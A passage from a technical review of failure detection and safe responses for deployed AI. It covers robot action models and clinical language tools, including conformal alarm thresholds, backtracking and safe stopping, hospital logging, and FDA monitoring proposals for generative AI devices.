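Given the same video, GPT-5 scored 0.91 on the open gripper but 0.49 on the wrong compartment, which is no better than chance. The comparison favours RC-NF, which was trained on 50 demonstrations of each task, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. RC-NF is also limited by its need for demonstrations, since it learns what is normal for particular tasks. It could lose track of an object if the arm hides it from the single camera.

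Zhou and colleagues demonstrated RC-NF on a real arm that was placing a ball in a drawer. When someone closed the drawer partway through, π0 without RC-NF carried on and failed, while RC-NF raised an alarm and paused the arm. They report no detection or false-alarm rates for the real robot.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a detector's alarm threshold from past scores so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit, under stated assumptions. With 99 successful runs and a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

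1. Run the robot until it has completed the task successfully 99 times. Don't use runs from which the detector learned.
2. Record the highest score in each run, since a single crossing is enough to raise an alarm.
3. Sort the 99 maximum scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate the rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *n* is the number of runs, *α* is the false-alarm limit and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here *k* = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
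5. Use the 95th smallest maximum as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds it.

If a new successful run resembles the 99 old ones, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5% chance. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

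The limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over many possible sets of calibration runs. For nine out of ten sets of 99 runs, the true rate will be between about 2% and 9%. More runs narrow this range.

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 runs. Agia and colleagues had only ten for their real-robot test, so even using the highest score as the threshold would guarantee only a rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9%. Seligmann and colleagues used 20, for which the formula also picks the highest score, so a single odd run can set the threshold. In one real task with X-VLA, VLA-FAIL raised no false alarms but caught only 52% of failures. Its feature distance alone caught 7%.

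Combining detectors adds false alarms, just as separate alarms for many hospital departments do. If two scores each have a 5% false-alarm limit, up to 10% of successful runs may trigger an alarm. Setting each limit at 2.5% keeps the total to at most 5% but requires at least 39 runs.

Some scores rise naturally during a run, so a constant threshold is not always best. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek use thresholds that change over time. VLA-FAIL uses a constant threshold because its tasks vary greatly in length, so two runs may be at different stages after the same amount of time.

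The calibration does not measure how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that produced random numbers could meet the 5% limit and would then catch about 5% of failures. To measure sensitivity, the operator needs failed runs too.

The key assumption is that new runs resemble the calibration runs. At a new site, different lighting or a higher camera may raise the scores of good runs, so that far more than 5% of them trigger alarms. A new model may produce scores on a different scale, which makes the old threshold meaningless.

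When SAFE was calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, with nothing else changed, its false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of five settings. Setting thresholds from expert demonstrations, as RC-NF and Gupta's monitor both do, can also cause false alarms, because a model may complete a task successfully but less tidily than the expert did.

An operator should therefore recalibrate at each site and after each update, using the model's own runs. If a run takes two minutes, 99 successful runs take a little over three hours.

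### Comparing the reported results

The table brings together the main results. Seen tasks are those on which the detector was trained or calibrated.

| Detector | Tasks | Setting | Seen or unseen tasks | Detection | Lead time | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel, Agia and colleagues | Pushing a chair, 20 runs | Real robot | Seen, some with new chair positions | 10 of 10 failures, 1 false alarm in 10 successes | Not measured; average alarm 9.6 s into the run | 14 s per video check |
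| *SAFE* | 18 tasks across two simulators | Simulation | Both | AUROC 0.81 seen, 0.78 unseen | Some alarms before the failure time marked by a person | Under 1 ms |
| *SAFE* | 13 tasks | Real robot | Both | AUROC 0.87 seen, 0.64 unseen | No average in seconds | Under 1 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues | Block and kitchen tasks | Real robot | Both | Balanced accuracy 97% seen, 91% and 97% unseen | Alarms near the marked start of failure, in simulation only | 1 ms |
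| VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues | Six tasks, two models | Real robot | Seen | Area under the precision–recall curve 0.63 to 1.00 | No average in seconds | 1 to 3 ms |
| Direction reversals, Gupta | Two tasks, three models | Simulation | Seen | AUROC 0.79 to 0.93 | None, because scores cover whole runs | 0.013 ms |
| RC-NF, Zhou and colleagues | Ten tasks with added faults | Simulation | Seen | AUROC 0.93 | Not measured; responds after the fault begins | Under 100 ms |

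The detection figures in different rows can't be ranked against each other. SAFE and Gupta used AUROC to measure how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones, while Zhou and colleagues used it to measure how well a score separates the time after a fault from the time before. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the chosen threshold.

The area under the precision–recall curve summarises the trade-off between the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. It depends on how often the robot fails, so a detector that guesses at random scores about 0.6 if 60% of runs fail and 0.04 if 4% do. A high value from a test with many failures is therefore a poor guide to alarm precision on a robot that rarely fails.

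None of these studies reports the average number of seconds between an alarm and the point when harm becomes unavoidable. Seligmann and colleagues come closest to a general measure of speed. Their score is the average fraction of a failed run that has passed when the alarm sounds, counting a missed failure as a full run and combining results across levels of precision. But the score's highest possible value is one minus the share of runs that failed, so a detector can look faster on a task because the robot fails at it more often.

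Detection delay also depends on more than computing time. RC-NF takes longer per check than VLA-FAIL, but it analyses the video directly, so it does not have to wait for the model's next chunk. The detectors were also timed on different graphics cards, although this hardly matters for those that take a few milliseconds or less.

Comparisons within one study are fairer because the detectors are tested on the same runs, but the results can still depend on the robot's model. When Seligmann and colleagues tested Sentinel's chunk comparison in simulation with X-VLA, its area under the precision–recall curve was 1.00, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. With π0.5, it fell to 0.45, while VLA-FAIL scored 0.72. A robot maker therefore has to test detectors on the model it plans to use.

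### Predicting failure or recognising a visual change

A detector may seem to predict failure when it only detects that the scene looks different. Agia and colleagues tested a robot on boxes of unfamiliar sizes, which it closed in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the images looked caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful run. Comparing action chunks caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in only 7% of the successful runs.

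In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran the model OpenVLA 100 times across five simulated tasks. They then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the image, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained linear readouts, which are weighted sums of the model's internal values, to pick out the steps shortly before a failure.

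The best readout had an AUROC of 0.97 on failed runs with the rectangle. A measure of how much the planned action changed when the image shifted slightly scored 0.50, no better than chance. Mahato and Ren then applied the same readout, without retraining, to runs in which the camera image jittered, and its AUROC fell to 0.69. The readout had therefore learned more than how the rectangle looks, but much of its performance did not carry over to another visual change.

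Even the 0.97 does not show that the readout can predict new failures. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the readout may have matched situations it had already seen. When the software found no specific error in a failed run, it recorded the failure at the time limit, so the steps "before failure" were always the last ones. The readout could have done well on these runs just by tracking elapsed time. Nobody checked the recorded failure times by hand.

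The readout also raised too many alarms. In runs with unaltered images, it averaged 3.3 separate warnings per run, although warnings were active for only 2.6% of steps. One reason is that Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for individual steps, and each run has many steps. Basing the threshold on each run's maximum score, as in conformal calibration, would reduce false alarms but might miss more failures.

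A better test would use new starting positions and random seeds, and failure times that people had checked. Mahato and Ren also recommend comparing the detector with one that sees only the camera images, to find out whether the internal features add anything. Operators can run a simpler test by changing the lighting or background in ways that don't stop the robot from succeeding, then counting the alarms. A detector that responds to appearance alone will raise many.

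Mahato and Ren tried a harmless change, altering the colours of the image, and recorded no failures in 100 runs. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures they recorded with unaltered images, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

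## What happens after an alarm

An operator can respond to an alarm in many ways, from saving a record to withdrawing the product. The table lists the main responses, roughly from weakest to strongest. Most of them work only if someone has prepared them in advance.

| Response | In a clinic | On a robot | What must be ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Save the suspect note and carry on | Save the video and motor commands | Storage, privacy rules and someone to read the records |
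| Warn | Highlight a doubtful sentence | Alert an operator while the arm keeps moving | A named recipient and a limit on the number of warnings |
| Abstain | Withhold the answer | Decline to start the task | Instructions on what to do instead |
| Hand over to a person | The doctor writes the note | A remote operator takes control | Trained staff and a safe way to wait for them |
| Switch to a simpler system | Keyword search replaces the model | A verified controller takes over | A tested substitute and a rule for switching |
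| Stop | Suspend the tool in one department | Bring the robot to a safe state | Authority to stop it and a tested procedure |
| Roll back | Restore the old prompt or snapshot | Restore the old model and its monitor | Old versions that still run |
| Withdraw | End use at every site | Remove the model from every robot | A list of sites and a way to work without it |

When a system can no longer be trusted to act, it is put into a condition called a safe state. For an AI scribe, that can mean turning it off. But shutting a system down is not always safer than a milder response, because a robot that loses power while carrying a tray of glass may drop it.

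### Weighing a failure against an interruption

Suppose a failure will follow an alarm with probability *p* and do harm *H*, and interrupting the system costs *C*. The simplest rule is to intervene when

*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

The next table applies this rule to an alarm that means a 2% chance of failure. The dollar amounts are invented, and the calculation assumes the response prevents all the harm.

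| Situation | Harm of failure | Possible response | Cost of response | Intervene above | Decision at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft note with a doubtful sentence | $1,000 | Highlight the sentence | $2 | 0.2% | Yes |
| The same note | $1,000 | Withhold the draft | $30 | 3% | No |
| Robot arm moving a bracket, nobody nearby | $200 | Stop and reset | $20 | 10% | No |
| The same arm, worker within reach | $100,000 | Stop and reset | $20 | 0.02% | Yes |
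| Robot lifting a patient | $100,000 | Stop at once | $5,000 | 5% | No |
| The same lift | $100,000 | Lower the patient to the bed | $50 | 0.05% | Yes |

The same score justifies highlighting a sentence in the clinic, doing nothing in an empty robot cell, and stopping the arm immediately when a worker is nearby. The $5,000 cost of stopping the lift reflects the risk that a sudden stop injures the patient. Some of these decisions depend heavily on the estimates. Withholding the note would be worthwhile if the harm were above $1,500, but stopping the arm near a worker would still be right if the harm were 50 times smaller.

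If a response prevents only a share *r* of the harm, the condition becomes *rpH* > *C*. When several responses meet this condition, the operator should choose the one with the largest *rpH* − *C*. Alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because most alarms are false, lowers *r*. If clinicians read only one highlighted sentence in five, *r* falls to 0.2 and the threshold for highlighting rises from 0.2% to 1%.

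A detector's score may not be a true probability. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, trained a small network to predict whether a robot's run would fail. They tested it on 2,772 new simulated runs of π0.5, of which 135 failed. At a threshold of 0.99, the network caught 80% of the failures and flagged 2.0% of the successes, so only about 67% of the flagged runs were failures. At 0.9, it caught 96% of the failures but flagged 6.1% of the successes, and only about 45% of the flagged runs were failures. An operator should use these measured rates in the rule instead of the raw score.

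### Switching off a clinical tool

Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, advises hospitals to decide who can switch a tool off before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates the authority to override the tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit and to bring it back. Any clinician may need to override a bad output in the middle of the night, but bringing the tool back can wait for someone who has seen the results of a retest. Hospitals can use drills to check whether staff know whom to call and whether that person can disable the software.

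Hospitals also need a way to work without the tool. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on language models may lose skills, which makes it harder to take a failing model offline. They recommend that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI, sometimes in simulations, although this takes time. They also recommend backup plans for critical functions and a list of people to inform when a model goes offline. Some staff may have built their own tools from private prompts, which the hospital can't suspend if it doesn't know about them.

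Switching a model off can delay care. Suppose a model sorts 600 patient messages a day and nurses would need three minutes to sort each one. Without the model, the hospital needs 30 extra nurse-hours a day. If it can find only 20 hours, the backlog will grow by 200 messages a day, and some of them may describe emergencies. A simple substitute, such as a search for "chest pain" and similar phrases, could help nurses choose which messages to read first, but it would miss emergencies that patients describe in other words.

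### Tracing patients and finding the cause

After a fault, the hospital has to find the patients it may have affected. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record called MedLog, which software creates each time it calls a model. It has nine fields:

- the header, with the time and an event number
- the model and its version
- the user or program that called it
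- the target, usually a patient
- the inputs, including the prompt
- internal artifacts, such as retrieved documents
- the outputs that people saw
- later outcomes
- user feedback

The software sends the first part of the record when the call begins, so a call that crashes still leaves a trace. It can add the outcome and feedback later.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital used a faulty prompt for three days and produced 6,000 notes with it, but the fault affected only records above a certain length. The hospital can find the 6,000 notes by searching its logs by prompt and date, then narrow them to 240 by input length. At five minutes each, checking 240 notes takes 20 hours instead of 500. If the provider instead caused the fault by updating the model without announcing it, the model name in the log may not have changed, and the hospital would have to search by date. The law also requires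 some failures to be reported.

Logging every call in detail takes a lot of storage and creates another collection of private data, so MedLog allows short records for routine use and detailed ones for a sample. Every call still needs at least a short record, because a hospital that logged only 10% of calls could not trace most of the affected patients. The artifacts field is optional, but without it the hospital may be unable to tell whether the model misread the right documents or received the wrong ones.

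The log can also reveal failures that don't show up in an average. A pilot in New York recorded 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss appointments. Only 2,122 were for evening appointments. Patients missed 58.5% of those appointments, but the model had predicted 31.7%. Women's health visits made up 42.2% of the evening appointments but only 5.9% of the others, which suggests the model had not learned how this group of patients behaved.

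To find out whether the prompt, the retrieval software or the model caused a fault, engineers can rerun the logged failures and change one part at a time:

1. Rerun each case several times with nothing changed. If the failure disappears, it may have been chance, or someone may already have changed the system.
2. Give the model the correct documents directly. If the answers improve, retrieval is the likely cause.
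3. Restore the old prompt and keep everything else the same.
4. Restore the old prompt's replacement, then run the old snapshot of the model with the current prompt and documents.

If supplying the correct documents fixes 34 of 40 failures, while restoring the old prompt fixes 5 and restoring the old snapshot fixes 6, the engineers should start with retrieval. Kellogg and colleagues advise changing prompts, tools and retrieval before changing the model. They also advise naming in advance the person responsible for finding the cause. Any repair is itself a change, so the hospital should rerun its regression suite before bringing the tool back.

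### Alarms that staff ignore

A pilot by Noori and colleagues in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, used a log to reduce unnecessary alarms from a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. Alarm rates in that hour were about the same for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. The unit stopped sending these alarms to physicians, who were already watching new patients closely. This reduces interruptions, but the unit relies on the physicians' close attention to catch any real emergency in the first hour.

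In the Bern log, old laboratory results also led to too few alarms. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest laboratory test was under 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could mistake the falling score for recovery. When the data are old, it would be better to withhold the score and ask for a new test.

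In a Vietnamese pilot with 15 tetanus patients, clinicians were more likely to ignore alarms about the most severely ill. Noori and colleagues suggest alarm fatigue as one explanation, but the clinicians may already have known these patients were in danger. Counting ignored alarms therefore can't show how many of them mattered.

### Retrying and backing up

A robot can often try again after a mistake, but its model may not recover well without help. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four models recovered from a failure during a task on a small robot arm. Recovery rates ranged from 3% for SmolVLA to 31% for π0.5.

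Retrying is harder when the model runs on a remote server, because the robot may still carry out movements already in its queue. If the gripper closes on nothing, the arm may still move to the bin as if it held the object. A University of Gothenburg thesis, *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, adds a check that compares the gripper's motor load and position with what the gripper should be doing. When they don't match, the software empties the queue, makes a short recovery movement and requests a new plan from the server.

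When a person deliberately caused empty grasps, π0.5 succeeded 32% of the time without the recovery software and every time with it. SmolVLA's success rate roughly doubled, from 40% to 82%, and the software added almost no delay. Empty grasps are the failure the check is designed to detect, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when a robot picks up the wrong object.

Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, responds to a predicted failure by moving the arm back along its recent path and letting the unchanged model try again. It records the arm's actual movements because a table or object may have blocked a commanded movement. On long simulated tasks, it raised the success rate from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5 and from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST. For π0.5, the gain was only 0.7 points on the runs not used to choose the settings.

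Backtracking can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. If *F* and *S* are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without it, *c* the share of failures it rescues and *b* the share of successes it disrupts, the change in the success rate is

*cF* − *bS*.

π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time on one set of simple tasks, so rescuing every failure would add only 0.8 points, while disrupting 1% of the successes would lose almost 1 point. On the long tasks, a version of Backtrack with a low alarm threshold and longer retreats cut π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points. Landeg and Tambe suspect that repeated retreats used up the time allowed for the task.

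Reversing the arm's movements does not return objects to their original positions. If the arm retraces its path past the point where it picked something up, the gripper reopens and may drop the object. A drop may be harmless for a plastic block but not for a glass bottle.

If retrying fails, the robot can ask for help. In *Recova* (2026), a language-model agent chooses a recovery, checks that the scene is workable again and resumes the task. When no recovery fits, a person demonstrates one, and that demonstration becomes training data for handling later failures. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the person may not respond in time.

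### Fallback plans from slow language models

A language model can suggest what to do in an unfamiliar situation, but its answer may arrive too late. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with AESOP, which they tested on delivery drones. A small model first checks whether the scene resembles earlier flights. If it doesn't, a larger model decides whether to continue or use one of several fallback plans, such as landing in a field.

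While the larger model is working, the drone must keep those plans possible. AESOP requires all of them to begin with the same movements:

*u*ᵢ(*t* + *k*) = *u*ⱼ(*t* + *k*) for every step *k* from 0 to *K*,

where *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the commands in any two fallback plans and *K* is the longest expected delay. In practice, this usually makes the drone slow down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's response delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that looked for a fallback only after confirming the danger succeeded 15% of the time. These success rates don't measure how well the model chose. In a separate test with written scenarios, GPT-4 recognised 89% of dangerous situations and wrongly intervened in 10% of harmless ones.

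The simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds. On the drone's own computer, queries took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. At 2.5 metres a second, the drone would travel about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4 if it did not slow down. Both models are now old, but an operator still has to measure a newer model's delay and decide what the robot will do if no answer arrives.

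*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that runs its slow model queries before an alarm. During normal flight, it asks models for possible landing places and likely dangers, which takes about 4 to 16 seconds per query. After an alarm, it needs only 0.011 seconds to check whether a place is safe and 1.28 seconds to plan a route. It can also avoid dangers such as a burning roof, which AESOP's fallback plans did not take into account.

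The safety check's accuracy depends on which embedding model it uses. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, its balanced accuracy was 90% with the best of three embedding models but 73% and 66% with the others. A language model asked on the spot reached 87% at best.

Another option is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes software that calculates which states a robot could soon reach and switches controllers if any are unsafe. Ganai and colleagues note that these calculations need a precise model of the surroundings, which may not be available in a cluttered building.

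*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) puts the robot's responses in a fixed order: stop, back up, make a new plan, then ask a person. It recommends reporting how often the robot uses each one, because a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping is of little use.

### Stopping without causing harm

Some robots can't stop safely at every moment. A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, so its safe state is standing still under active control (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). This is a problem for certified protective stops, which usually cut the power.

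Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a monitor to estimate

*V*(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches a stable pose without falling or colliding, if it begins to stop in state *x*).

The monitor was trained on simulated stops, started from many points in a task, and on records of whether the robot stayed upright. It was then used on a real humanoid. If the monitor's estimate of whether the robot can stop safely falls below a chosen threshold, the robot stops before it reaches a position where stopping would be unsafe.

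A robot arm can drop what it is holding. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models retrained not to perform a particular task. Some models never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but always did when they took over midway. With one training method, the robot completed the forbidden task in only 11.7% of simulated runs, but 27.5% of runs involved a physical incident such as a dropped object.

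The researchers then trained a model to hold the arm still and keep the gripper as it was. The model completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs, with no recorded incidents. They included only tasks in which a simple programmed hold had already proved safe, so an operator with a reliable alarm might use the programmed hold instead. Neither hold would suit a robot that is pressing on someone's hand.

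Holding still may also be wrong when a robot is carrying a person. *ARC-2* (2026) considers a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. It proposes that the robot switch to a restricted mode, return the patient to a supported position and then ask a qualified operator to take over. The robot would still cut power immediately if it broke a hard safety limit. The robot's maker therefore has to test the response at each stage of the lift, including when neither the bed nor the wheelchair supports the patient.

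Restarting a robot also needs care, because restoring its software does not undo changes in its surroundings. Its saved plan may refer to an object that has since moved, so *Physical AI* recommends fresh observations of the robot and its surroundings before reusing an old plan.

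## What clinical deployments are required to monitor

In the United States, the legal duty to monitor a clinical language model depends mainly on whether it counts as a medical device. Federal law defines a device by its purpose, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that its maker intends to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless Congress has exempted it. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) divides this software into standalone programs, such as one that measures tumours on scans, and software that drives a physical device.

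### Which tools count as medical devices

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made several exceptions, including one for administrative software and one for some software that advises clinicians. The second applies only if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice, among other conditions. It does not cover advice to patients. The table gives the likely status of some common tools, though the FDA judges each product by what it does and what its maker intends it for.

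| Tool | Likely status in the US |
| --- | --- |
| AI scribe that drafts a note from a visit | Usually not a device |
| Software that finds and summarises old records for a clinician | Usually not a device |
| Software that suggests a treatment and shows the clinician why | May fall under the exception for advice |
| General chatbot that answers health questions | Currently outside FDA oversight |
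| App that tells patients how to change their insulin dose | Device |
| Software that reads chest X-rays and drafts the report | Device |

A scribe could become a device if its maker added a feature that suggested diagnoses nobody had mentioned during the visit.

If a tool is not a medical device, its maker has no duty under device law to report injuries, investigate complaints or retest the tool after a change. But an AI scribe that records the wrong dose of warfarin can do as much harm as a device that recommends it. For these tools, a hospital has to use its contract with the vendor to get what it needs, such as notice of model changes and access to logs, and do the rest of the monitoring itself.

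A lawyer told the trade news site MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are designed to avoid functions that would trigger device rules, and that companies are waiting for the FDA to explain what it will require. A government spokesperson told the site that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI components, but none enabled by generative AI.

Sources disagree about that zero. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, cites an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational language model wrapped around a fixed medical protocol, so the disagreement may only be about what counts as a generative AI device.

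### Current duties of US device makers

Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that would likely cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker.

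These reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the software. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribes penicillin, the hospital may record the patient's severe reaction as a prescribing error, especially if it didn't keep the summary. The reports also don't show how often a device fails, since 20 reports could come from a thousand uses or a million. ECRI, the nonprofit that collects reports of device problems, has announced that it will work with the FDA, according to Health Data Management. ECRI's own reports can also miss harm when staff don't recognise that software played a part.

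Makers must also run a quality system under rules that the FDA revised in February 2026 to follow the international standard ISO 13485. They must investigate complaints, correct faults and verify design changes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies a gap in these rules for generative AI, which is that a design change triggers new verification after release, but a device's performance can drift without one. If a device becomes less accurate because the patient population has changed, its maker could therefore have no specific trigger to retest it until complaints arrive.

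A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker agree on certain changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will make and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's client alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

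In an invented example, software flags possible bleeding on head scans, and its maker wants to retrain it each year as hospitals buy new scanners. The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) requires each new version to catch at least 95% of bleeds overall and at least 92% on every type of scanner. The maker can release a version that meets these thresholds without a new submission to the FDA. The plan doesn't allow the release of a version that misses any of them, or of a version for children if the plan covers only adults. This is the same as running a regression suite with a threshold for each group, except that the FDA has agreed to the thresholds.

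Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) work less well when a device calls a language model hosted by another company. The device maker can plan to move from one model snapshot to the next and specify the tests, but it can't apply the plan to an update it doesn't know about.

Few device makers appear to have made formal plans for monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a post-deployment surveillance plan, which suggests that the FDA has not routinely required one for authorisation. Makers of the other 91% still have to handle complaints and report injuries, and some may check performance without having put a plan in their submission. The figure is also weak evidence about language models, because radiology tools made up 77% of the AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025.

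### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out ideas for monitoring these devices and asks for public comments. It is not binding, and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Covington notes that the main guidance on AI devices came years after a similar FDA discussion paper in 2019, so formal rules for generative AI may also be years away.

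#### Sorting tools by risk

The FDA proposes judging each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The four levels of independence are giving information without directing the user, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The examples below come from Innolitics' account of the paper.

| | Lower harm if wrong | Higher harm if wrong |
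| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The amount of testing and monitoring would increase with both how independently a device acts and how much harm its errors could cause. A device that only gives advice could still need more evidence than one that acts alone, if bad advice could be fatal.

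A maker could not lower a function's level of independence by adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells the patient what to do. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chatbot may begin with general information and end up recommending a treatment. It is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is right. For tools that decide how urgently someone needs care, it would count both overestimates and underestimates of urgency as errors, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to the emergency department.

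Lenz compares the scheme to the standard method for assessing device risk, which considers how likely and how severe a harm is. A more independent device gets less human oversight, so an error is more likely to reach a patient. This reasoning assumes that oversight works. If clinicians skim a device's drafts before approving them, "acting under supervision" may be little safer than acting alone.

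#### Monitoring after release

Before release, the maker would benchmark the device and then confirm that it works in clinical conditions, possibly using shadow deployment. The tests would cover the whole finished device, including the underlying model, prompts, retrieval software and filters.

These results would become the baseline for later monitoring. The law firm WSGR describes three methods that the FDA is considering.

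The first is periodic re-benchmarking, in which the maker would repeat the tests on a schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model, and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. An unannounced update would not trigger a retest, so the maker might not discover it until the next scheduled one. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect an unexpected change by a cloud provider.

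In sampled clinician review, qualified clinicians independent of the maker would grade a sample of real inputs and outputs against fixed criteria. This can reveal problems that no stored case covers. But if the reviewers graded 200 outputs in a month and found no serious errors, that would show only that the serious error rate was probably below 1.5%. The reviewers would also need access to patient records, which the hospital usually controls.

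The third method is to watch for drift in the patients, the data or the model's components, using analyses and alarm thresholds chosen in advance. It can run continuously at low cost, but the maker would still need some labelled cases to tell whether a change caused harm.

The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate them. It would expect an expert grader to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes a passage that applies the same expectation to a language model used as a grader. The maker of a device built on an OpenAI model could then not use another OpenAI model to grade it. This would change current practice, since most of the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used OpenAI models as judges.

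#### Changes made by model providers

A device maker would remain responsible for testing its product even when another company supplies the model. The FDA asks how makers should detect a provider's updates, and Covington suggests contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the provider to keep a model snapshot available for a year and give 90 days' notice before retiring it. Technical controls could include regular checks with test prompts.

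The FDA also suggests letting model developers send it confidential information in a voluntary "master file". The file could describe the model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing trade secrets.

A master file would help the FDA compare the many devices built on one model. It would help less with monitoring, because hospitals could not read it and a file written before an update would not describe the updated model. It could help with silent updates if the developer kept a promise to announce every change. Developers may see little reason to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose".

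Once the maker knows about a change, it has to decide whether it needs permission to adopt the new version. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering an approach in which the maker might only have to record some changes in its quality system, while others would need FDA authorisation first. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would fall between these two options.

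#### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the maker promises more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a pre-release study tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that no such study would predict. Device makers would also save money before they had any sales. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the answer, but its statistical point is sound because few studies are large enough to rule out rare errors.

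Patients are exposed to a deployed device's errors while the maker looks for them. Suppose a device passes a study of 300 cases with no serious errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%. Suppose also that the true rate is 0.5% and hospitals use the device 2,000 times a day. If reviewers check a random 1% of outputs and recognise every serious error they see, they will find their first one after ten days on average. By then, the device will have made about 100 serious errors.

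A lower error rate would lengthen the wait without reducing that number. If reviewers check a share *q* of outputs, the device makes an average of 1/*q* serious errors for each one they find. Reviewing 10% would cut the figure from 100 to 10 but would require grading 200 outputs a day. The trade is therefore easier to justify when errors are reversible, or when the hospital can review every output at first and reduce the share as evidence builds up. For a device that starts stroke treatment by itself, 100 serious errors before the first discovery would be unacceptable.

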